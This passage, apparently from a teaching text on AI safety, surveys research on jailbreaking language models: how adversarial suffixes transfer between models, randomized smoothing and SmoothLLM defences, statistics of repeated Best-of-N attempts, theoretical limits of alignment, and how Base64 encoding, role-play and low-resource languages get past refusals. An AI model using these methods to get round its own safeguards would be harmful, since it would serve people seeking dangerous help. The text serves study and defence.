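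Some attacks change what the model does without giving the attacker anything useful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a search for one suffix that would work on many requests. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, responded but wrote about something else, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. Their replies scored 0.05 or less on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while a smaller Llama model scored about 0.28.

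Gradient attacks on text work less well on these models than they did on Vicuna, but it is harder to judge how much safety this implies. All of these models are open and fairly small, and outsiders can't compute gradients on the largest commercial systems. The attacks may also be too weak, as they were in early 2023. Tan and colleagues kept their searches short to save computing power, but still succeeded on 12.3% of coding requests to the 20-billion-weight model, three times the rate for their standard set of harmful requests.

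### Why an attack on one model works on another

A student who can't compute a chatbot's gradients can find an attack on a small open model and then try it on the larger chatbot, hoping it transfers. Wang described this approach when explaining how gradient methods could work against ChatGPT.

Researchers knew about transfer in images from the start. Szegedy and colleagues saw it in 2013 between networks trained on different data, and the Taiwanese homework with hidden classifiers depends on it. In tests by Crawford and colleagues, attacks that made larger changes were much more likely to affect separately trained copies of a network.

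The 2023 suffixes also transferred, though very unevenly. Zou and colleagues tried them on 388 harmful requests to commercial models of the time:

| Model | Request alone | Best suffix found on Vicuna | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

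The figures in the last column are higher because the attacker gets several tries at each request. Longer searches eventually made transfer worse, apparently because the suffix became too closely fitted to the models used to find it. Zou and colleagues suspected that the OpenAI models did badly because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. Zou, Wang and colleagues later wrote in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a summary for general readers, that the reasons for transfer were "not fully understood".

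One explanation is that models trained on similar data come to represent their inputs in similar ways, so an input that exploits one model's representation also exploits another's. Gorton and Lewis cite image research from 2018 and 2019 for this view. The best test of it on language models is *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, by Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), who ran each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times on each of 20 open models. They compared two models' representations by checking how often the same prompts, out of 10,000 harmless ones, were most alike in both. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

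That is only a correlation, so they also tried making models more similar. They trained one model to imitate another's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the first model's refusals so that it would still refuse. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, and the same happened in the other two pairs. This makes the suspicion about Vicuna and ChatGPT much more plausible.

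Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the representations and not merely gaps in safety training. The experiment supports the first half of that better than the second. Two models with similar representations might well have similar gaps in their safety training, and imitation may have changed more than the similarity score. (Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, and transfer didn't follow the same curve.)

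In toy networks, researchers can control the representations directly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to say which of several classes had the most evidence. Each network had to squeeze the evidence through fewer dimensions than there were classes, so the features overlapped. They then tried attacks found on one network on others trained from different random starting weights:

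- When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features in its own way, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When the inputs came in linked pairs, the arrangements were partly alike, and 33% transferred.
- When a single pattern linked all the classes, the arrangements were almost identical, and 98% transferred.

The last result has a simple mathematical explanation. If two arrangements of features differ only by a rotation, the angles between features are the same in both. Those angles determine which change to the input works best, so the same change is the best attack on both networks.

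Stevinson and colleagues also studied vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. An attack that turned "truck" into "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps between classes predicted. The match was close (a correlation of 0.89) when they forced ten classes through two dimensions, but weak (0.16) with ten dimensions. Networks with different starting weights developed similar overlaps, which is necessary for overlaps to explain transfer, but the researchers didn't measure whether attacks transferred between these networks.

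*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this account to the fragile features of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones, and on artificial data with known fragile features, they dropped exactly those features. If fragile features come from the data, models trained on similar data will share many of them. Shared features are probably a large part of why attacks transfer. The evidence is very good in toy networks, decent in language models and indirect in realistic image classifiers.

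Transfer may also be useful in defence. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) looks at whether jailbreaks for large models also work on small ones. If they do, a small model could check prompts with little compute before they reach the large one.

### Randomized smoothing, with pictures and with prompts

Wang gave randomized smoothing as an example of a defence that might carry over. To classify an image, the software makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel in each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and tends to mask it.

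Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. Let the noise follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the classifier gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies and its second most common label to a share p_B. Then no change to the picture shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

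can alter the smoothed answer. Length has the same meaning as in the 2013 attack on image classifiers, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. With two labels, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 90%, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes for label A as the cloud moved. In the example, even that classifier would give label A to more than half of the copies until the change reached 0.64. The theorem holds regardless of how the classifier works. The software has to estimate each label's share of the votes from samples, so in practice the guarantee holds with very high confidence rather than certainty.

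On ImageNet, one smoothed classifier had 67% accuracy on unaltered images and a guaranteed accuracy of 49% against any change shorter than 0.5. A change of that length is fairly small, since moving every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 4/255 makes a change of length about 6.

Using this on a chatbot means deciding what counts as noise and how to take a vote when the answers are paragraphs. Wang asked the class both questions, then showed them one existing solution, from *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023). The software makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes some of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a separate check marks each answer as jailbroken or not. The software then returns one of the answers that received the majority mark.

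Suppose a string of nonsense makes a model answer "42" to every question, as in the Harvard experiment, and the check looks for 42s. The string depends on its exact characters, so it stops working in most of the altered copies, but the question is still readable despite the typos. Most copies will therefore produce an answer other than 42, and the user gets one of those answers.

SmoothLLM also comes with a guarantee. It assumes that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. If α is the probability that a random copy has at least that many changes, and N is the number of copies, then

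P(defence succeeds) = the sum over t from N/2 to N of C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where N is even and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an α of 70% gives the defence a 95% chance of success. An α of 40% gives it only 37%, so voting makes things worse if most copies still carry a working attack.

The arithmetic of voting carries over from images to prompts, but the guarantee it gives is weaker. Cohen and colleagues measure how the classifier votes on noisy copies of one image and derive a guarantee that covers every sufficiently small change to it, including those from attacks nobody has invented. Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is fragile and derive the chance of stopping it, so their guarantee doesn't cover attacks that aren't fragile.

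In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption that an attack always fails once enough of its characters are changed. On two models with 7 billion weights, they found it too strict. The attacks' success rate fell quickly as they changed more characters but didn't reach zero. For one suffix attack on Llama 2, their fitted curve gives a success rate of about 4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. They replaced "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε", which gives a weaker but more believable guarantee. The value of ε has to come from testing known attacks, however, so the guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

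In experiments by Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of suffix attacks, which it was built to stop, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to under 1% on both. A version of the attack adapted to the defence did no better. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes persuasive prompts in ordinary English, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Wang's claim on a slide that SmoothLLM "works" is therefore true for nonsense suffixes but somewhat overstated for other attacks.

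The defence also has drawbacks. Ten copies require ten times as many queries. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues could avoid some of this loss by having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote found no jailbreak.

Other papers have changed the noise or the vote. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) rewrites the prompt while keeping its meaning, and reports a better balance between safety and ordinary performance than earlier defences. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the replies of chatbots that accept pictures into classes such as harmful and harmless. The chatbot then counts as a classifier, so the original kind of guarantee is available again. Sorting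 the replies was thus much easier than Wang's other problem, finding noise for text that matches what an attacker can do. *CluCERT* (2025) proposes a newer guarantee for text but still describes the use of smoothing there as limited.

### How far the comparison holds

The difficulty with noise arises because the two kinds of attacker face different constraints. Someone attacking an image classifier has to keep the picture looking the same, because otherwise the new label might be correct. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone, as Carlini and colleagues point out, and can make the prompt as long and strange as the chatbot will accept. The 8/255 limit has no natural equivalent here, and a guarantee about small changes covers very little of what this attacker can do. Indirect prompt injection is closer to the image problem, since the attacker may need to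 hide text in a page that people also read.

The attack can also be readable. A Duke student who argues that their effort deserves an A isn't relying on exact characters, so typos don't ruin the argument. Rewording helped even the suffix attacks. Zou and colleagues had one team member spend up to 30 seconds on each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, changing only the part a person would understand, and nearly all of them then succeeded. The mathematics of small perturbations doesn't explain why this works.

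Success also means something different for attacks on language models. An attack on an image classifier can usually succeed by producing any wrong label, but a jailbreak has to get a good answer to a particular question, so the model must still be able to give one. The Qwen models that wrote about fitness tips would have counted as successfully attacked on an image benchmark, but the attacker got nothing useful. This makes jailbreaks harder to score. When Tan and colleagues counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the success rate on their smallest model was 93.3%, compared with 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the replies. It also makes more capable models more valuable targets. One of the small models that Carlini and colleagues attacked gave poor advice once it stopped refusing, probably because it lacked the knowledge to give better advice.

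The comparison between image classifiers and language models holds best for the networks themselves. In both, inputs that break the model exist even when ordinary testing doesn't find them, gradients help locate them, and they often work on other models, apparently for the same reason. A student who has attacked an image classifier can expect all this of a chatbot, but shouldn't expect the attacks to look alike or a proof that a defence works to carry over. The history of image defences is also discouraging. Zou and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers almost never used the best ones because of their drawbacks and narrow protection.

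## The size of the input space

Many language models have a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. A prompt of 20 tokens, or about 15 English words, can therefore be any of 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ strings. A developer who tested a billion of these strings would have covered 10⁻⁹¹ of the total. Real prompts can be thousands of tokens long.

The arithmetic is right, but a large input space doesn't by itself make testing uninformative. A program that multiplies two 50-digit numbers also has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and programmers trust it after a handful of tests because they can prove that long multiplication always works. Nobody has a proof like that for a language model, but if a chatbot fails on 1% of the prompts people send, 500 tests drawn from those prompts will almost certainly reveal a failure, however many strings remain untested.

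The size of the space matters less than how common the failures are and how well an attacker can search for them. In a secret-word game where the password is ten lower-case letters, there are about 140 trillion possibilities, too many for blind guessing. But if the chatbot reveals whether each letter is right, an attacker can search the same space one letter at a time and needs at most 260 guesses.

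### What thirty failures rule out

Suppose a student tries 30 times to get the password and fails every time. If each try works with probability p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. The student can therefore rule out success rates above about 10% at 95% confidence. An attack that works 5% of the time would still fail 30 times in a row in about one case in five.

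For larger numbers of failures there is a handy approximation: n failures in a row rule out success rates above about 3/n.

| Tries, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance that this many tries would have found a weakness that works once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

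If each try independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a weakness, a class of 100 students making 100 tries each has about a 63% chance of finding it, while one student making 30 tries would almost certainly miss it.

These figures assume that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance that another works. Randomly chosen wordings, each tried in a fresh conversation, come close to this, but students' tries in a classroom usually don't. Suppose one wording in 10,000 works every time and the rest never work. If the class tries 10,000 different wordings chosen at random, it still has a 63% chance of finding one that works. If each of 100 students instead repeats one wording 100 times, the class tests only 100 wordings, and its chance drops to about 1%.

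Guided search also breaks the assumption, this time in the attacker's favour. A student whose mark moves from 75 to 78 uses that result to choose the next message, which should then have a better chance of working. Programs that follow gradients and models trained to write attacks do the same much faster. The chance of success then changes between attempts, so no single p can be put into the formula, and 30 failures by a blind guesser are weak evidence about whether someone who learns from each failure will succeed on the thirty-first try.

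### How success grows with the number of tries

Researchers have measured what happens when an attacker keeps trying. In the best-studied method, Best-of-N jailbreaking, published in 2024, a program makes small random changes to a request and sends new versions until one gets an answer. The program doesn't use earlier results to choose the next version, so the assumption that attempts are independent fits fairly well.

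For one request, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially. The average over many requests behaved differently. For most models, the attack success rate (here the share of target requests on which at least one of k tries worked) roughly followed a power law, which is much slower:

−log(attack success rate after k tries) ≈ a k⁻ᵇ

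where a and b depend on the model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how both can be true. Imagine three requests with success rates of 10%, 1% and 0.01% per try. After 100 tries, the chances of having succeeded are almost 100%, 63% and 1%, an average of 55%. After 1,000 tries the average is 70%, and after 10,000 it is 88%. The easy requests give way early, and from then on progress depends on the hardest one.

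With many requests, the average follows a power law if enough of them are very hard, meaning that the density of requests with success rate p behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches zero. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and found this tail of very hard requests for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models of the time. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the attack eventually worked on every request, so there was no such tail and success rose faster than a power law.

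The hardest requests therefore matter most for a forecast, and a small test gives the least information about them. The obvious method is to measure each request's success rate over 100 tries and put it into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. But a request with no successes in 100 tries then gets a rate of zero, and the forecast is that it will never succeed. To avoid this, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to the success rates of all the requests together. This leads to

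success after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n tries) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve, and a larger α means faster growth. If an attack has worked on 60% of requests after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%.

A curve fitted to the results of 100 tries per request was used to forecast the result of 1,000 tries, for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. When the attack made random changes to requests sent to GPT-4.1-mini, the obvious method predicted a success rate of 77.2% and the fitted curve predicted 89.4%, while the true rate was 92.6%. On the same model, a program trained to write adversarial suffixes did better than random changes on the first try but had fallen behind by the fifteenth, so anyone comparing the two attacks on one try per request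 would have picked the wrong one as more dangerous.

The power law itself is in dispute. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment*, based on experiments with small open models, that the exponent rises gradually with the number of tries because extremely resistant requests are rarer than a beta distribution implies. Biroli's alternative, fitted to at most 100 altered versions of each request, gave good predictions for 10,000. The disagreement matters most for long extrapolations, where a fixed exponent would tend to overstate the model's safety. Neither method covers guided search.

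Repeated attempts also magnify scoring errors. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, after 100 tries it will record at least one false success on 63% of requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, collected 100 replies to each request without changing its wording. A keyword check found at least one success on every request. A stricter judge, a language model scoring the content of the replies, found one on 50%, which is still high for an attack that only repeats the request.

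### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A developer faces the same problem on a larger scale, testing perhaps a few thousand prompts before the public sends billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict failures that did not appear in the smaller test.

A refusal doesn't show how close a query came to working, so they measure the probability p that each test query gets a harmful reply, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many replies. They call p the query's elicitation probability and convert it to a score that rises with p:

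ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods, suggests that for the highest scores log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. To forecast the highest score among n queries, set S equal to 1/n and solve:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues estimated a and b by using ordinary least squares to fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

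Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Under the straight-line assumption, the exponent shrinks by the same third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. A developer could therefore see only refusals in the first thousand queries and still have good reason to worry about the next hundred thousand.

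To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They measured the probability that several Claude models would reply with one specific harmful statement. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some missed by so much that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error here, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

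They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even when every individual p is tiny, just as the class of 100 students can succeed when no single student is likely to. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

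One specific sentence is a narrow target, because a model can give the same information in many ways. A smaller, more realistic experiment used full replies sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a telltale keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether any query would work more than half the time.

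These forecasts are useful, but they make the strong assumptions that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. They are also based on only ten data points and on models from 2024. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, well short of the billions of queries that a popular chatbot receives. The method estimates how often many people will encounter a failure by chance, but someone deliberately searching for one could find it much sooner.

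### Do failures have to exist?

One way researchers have tried to prove that failures exist without finding them is to use the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on an artificial task, which was to classify points in 500 dimensions by whether they lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

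By the 3/n rule, random testing put the network's error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million. Yet projected gradient descent, adapted to stay on the sphere, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points on the inner sphere. That is very close for this space, where the two nearest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues then proved that any classifier with errors on the inner sphere must have them close by. If its accuracy there is p, at least 50%, and the space has n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

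Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as in randomized smoothing. The proof asks how to place the errors as far as possible from everything else. The best arrangement is to gather them in a cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator, so most points are far from it. In 500 dimensions almost all of the surface lies near the equator, and a cap with 1% of it has to start at a height of about 0.10. A typical point is then only about 0.1 away from an error. To double that distance, the developer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to about two in a million.

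*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) contains a similar theorem. If a class takes up enough of the space, a random point from it is very likely to be misclassified or to have an adversarial example nearby.

Both results depend heavily on how the data are spread out. Photographs do not cover a sphere evenly, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible. Gilmer and colleagues found that robustness could improve a lot on handwritten digits. They constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay an average distance of 6.59 from a digit, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary network with a similar error rate. The theorem also doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors. On the spheres, a simpler network trained on unlimited data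 learned the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples.

For language models, the best-known argument comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything, and it can be tiny. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The theorem needs two assumptions. The bad part must keep an average score of γ or lower, with γ below zero, after any prompt. The two parts must also remain distinguishable, so that each new sentence written by the bad part is, on average, evidence of at least β that it came from there (β is a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart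 two distributions are). There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The mechanism is Bayesian updating. Suppose the odds on the bad part start at 1 to a billion and β is 5, so that a typical sentence in the bad part's style multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. After four sentences the odds are about 1 to 2, and after five they are about 72 to 1 in favour of the bad part. If safety training made the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only one or two more sentences. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker needs more text than in a single prompt.

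The proof assumes that the model contains a part that behaves badly after every possible prompt, which is a much stronger condition than giving bad behaviour a non-zero probability. A language model gives nearly every string at least a minute probability, but one trained to recover after a stretch of bad text might have no such part. People often leave out this assumption and summarise the result as a proof that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with non-zero probability, and Wolf and colleagues describe it in similar terms.

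An attacker still has to find the prompt. The proof takes the prompt's sentences from the bad part, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge nobody can access directly in practice. As a substitute, they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the original model. The original became disagreeable too after about three sentences, close to what their estimates implied. So the mechanism does seem to exist in at least one older model, and an attacker can sometimes find a good enough substitute for the bad part. However, the guarantee covers only the next sentence, and a model that is briefly rude won't necessarily give detailed help with something harmful.

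A newer theorem needs no mixture. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, start from a common design in which each layer of a language model adds something to its input x:

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

Layer normalisation (LN) rescales its input to a limited size, so f(LN(x)) is also limited in size. To make the layer output a chosen y, an attacker needs an x equal to y − f(LN(x)). The distance between the right-hand side and y is limited, so the right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some x in the ball satisfies the equation. The same argument works for every layer, so for any chosen output of the whole stack, there is an input that produces it. Safety training can't prevent this, because the proof works for any continuous f.

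In the theorems, x can be any list of numbers, but someone typing into a chatbot can supply only the lists that stand for tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly apply to typed prompts. They also point out that an input can exist without being feasible to find, and that an attacker who has to specify the harmful text in advance learns nothing from seeing the model repeat it. Their result is a good reason to doubt that training alone can make an output impossible, but it doesn't help estimate how hard a particular chatbot is to jailbreak.

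### What a student may conclude

One real success refutes the claim that a chatbot never reveals its password, but the student still knows little about how often the chatbot does so. With one success in 50 independent tries, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.05% to 11%. The student can easily learn more by sending the successful message again in 20 new conversations. If it works in 15 of them, they have found a dependable weakness. If it never works again, the first success may have been luck, or the person or program judging the reply may have made a mistake.

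A student who tries 50 different wordings and reports only the one that worked has selected it for its success, so its success rate on that first test will be too high. The student has to measure the rate again on new tries, separate from the old ones.

A long run of failed attacks puts an upper limit on the likely success rate, but only for attacks of the same kind. After 10,000 independent failures, a student can say with 95% confidence that that kind of attack works less than about 0.03% of the time, which still allows up to about 300 successes in a million tries. If all the attempts were polite requests in plain English, the student has learned almost nothing about requests in an unusual encoding, or about an attacker who can see the model's gradients.

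A failed attack is better evidence of robustness when the attacker has shown that their search can find a solution where one exists, which is why Carlini and colleagues tried their attacks on puzzles with known solutions. A student can do a small version of this check by writing a system prompt with a deliberate loophole and counting how many tries a classmate needs to find it.

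## Mismatched generalization between abilities and safety training

A chatbot that refuses a request in plain English may still answer it in another form. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that this happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. They called this mismatched generalization.

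Suppose a teacher trains a small model to guard a secret word, using 1,000 English requests for the word, each paired with a refusal. A student then asks for the word in Portuguese. If the model can't understand Portuguese, it will probably reply with something irrelevant and not reveal the word. If it can understand Portuguese and learned from the examples never to reveal the word, it will refuse. But the examples also fit a narrower rule, which is to refuse when an English sentence asks for the word. A model that understands Portuguese but learned the narrower rule will reveal the word, because its training did not discourage answering requests in Portuguese.

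So the model can become less safe just by getting better at Portuguese, with no change to its refusal training.

### The 2023 study

Wei and colleagues tested 30 ways of presenting a harmful request, including leaving it unchanged as a control, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all from early 2023. They started with 32 requests, half from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's safety testing. The developers had used such examples to guide their safety training, so the models should have been well prepared for them.

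They then tried the three best methods on GPT-4 and Claude with 317 more requests, which GPT-4 had written and both models refused when asked plainly. The team didn't look at the new requests until the results were in, so they couldn't tune the methods to fit them.

The team read the replies and labelled each one as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The last label keeps a model that misunderstood the request from getting credit for refusing it. This matters most for encoded requests. In one method, the request was in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the model had to reply in Base64 too. The results on the 32 requests were:

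| Model | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe here mainly because it couldn't follow the encoded request, and it failed on a harmless one too. GPT-4 could follow the encoding and answered about a third of the harmful requests when they were encoded, compared with 3% when they were asked plainly. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at declining ordinary harmful requests, but its ability to follow the encoding made it vulnerable in a way the weaker model wasn't.

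GPT-4 still refused two thirds of the encoded requests, though, so its refusals largely extended to Base64. When the request was in Base64 but the reply was in ordinary text, GPT-4 answered only three of 32 requests (9%), compared with one when asked plainly. Most of the effect therefore depended on encoding both the request and the reply. That still fits the hypothesis, since refusals written in Base64 were presumably very rare in safety training, but nobody outside OpenAI could check. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that without access to the training data they had only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses.

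Role-play prompts worked much better on GPT-4 than on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. The most effective one worked on 75% of the requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude. The paper's text says that all four popular role-play prompts in the test failed on Claude every time, but its results table shows one working on 9% of requests. Refusing role-play did not protect Claude from the other methods, and at least one of them got an answer from it for each of the 32 requests. On the 317 held-out requests, at least one of the three best methods worked 99% of the time.

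Wei and colleagues concluded that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it, and human reviewers have the same trouble. Making the model larger doesn't solve the problem, because each new ability adds forms of request that safety training has to cover, and an attacker can combine these forms. The models could also help find the gaps. When asked to invent a disguise for a request, Claude suggested Base64, and GPT-4 suggested Spanish with some letters replaced by digits.

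Parity is a sensible requirement, but developers still need a method for making refusals extend as far as abilities do.

### Other languages

Comparing languages is a good way to test the hypothesis because researchers can estimate how much of each one a model saw in pretraining. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and gave three open models the same harmful requests in each. On average, the models refused 87.9% of requests in common languages such as English and Chinese, 78.9% in a middle group that includes Hindi and Thai, and 43.9% in six rarer languages such as Swahili and Khmer. The drop was much steeper for Qwen2.5 (85.6% to 28.8%) than for Gemma 2 (94.5% to 70.3%).

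These figures count refusals, not how many answers were useful. Some of the replies in Khmer may have been of as little use to an attacker as GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to Base64.

A model might answer a harmful request in Khmer because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues looked at the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers h(x) for each prompt x. They averaged it over harmful prompts (μ_H) and over harmless ones (μ_N) in the common languages. The direction from one average to the other, scaled to length 1, is

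v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

and the harmfulness score of a new prompt is h(x) · v, which measures how far its activity lies along that direction.

The score worked well even in languages not used to compute it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, including some languages in which the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts in the rarer languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses. When Aziz and colleagues added a multiple of v to the model's activity, the model refused many of the harmful prompts it had not refused before, though the rarer languages needed a larger multiple.

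Applied to the secret word, this means the model can often detect a request for it in Portuguese, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. This claim is more specific than the one from 2023, and it suggests a repair that doesn't require retraining the models. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the common languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare one. The classifier strengthens the signal when a prompt looks harmful and removes it when a prompt looks harmless. In the rare languages, the models had refused harmful requests about 34 percentage points more often than harmless ones, and the classifier raised that difference to 54.5 points.

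Other researchers disagree about how much of the safety signal the languages share. *Refusal Direction is Universal* (2025) found that a direction computed from English controls refusal in 13 other languages almost perfectly. But *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that only one of those 14 languages, Yoruba, is truly low-resource. It also found that directions from languages in which the model was fairly safe worked broadly, while directions from the least safe languages didn't work reliably anywhere. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that low-resource prompts connect only weakly to the model's English safety representations, though the evidence is correlational. These results may be compatible with those of Aziz and colleagues, since a signal can be strong enough to separate harmful prompts from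 harmless ones but too weak to cause a refusal.

If missing examples cause the gap, adding them should close it. Zahraa Al Sahili tested this in a five-week project for a course run by BlueDot, an AI safety education organisation. Al Sahili, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, trained a small reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, on about 1,000 safety examples. The share of safe replies, averaged over English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi, was:

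| Safety training | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| English examples only | 66.0% |
| Requests translated, reasoning in English | 80.5% |
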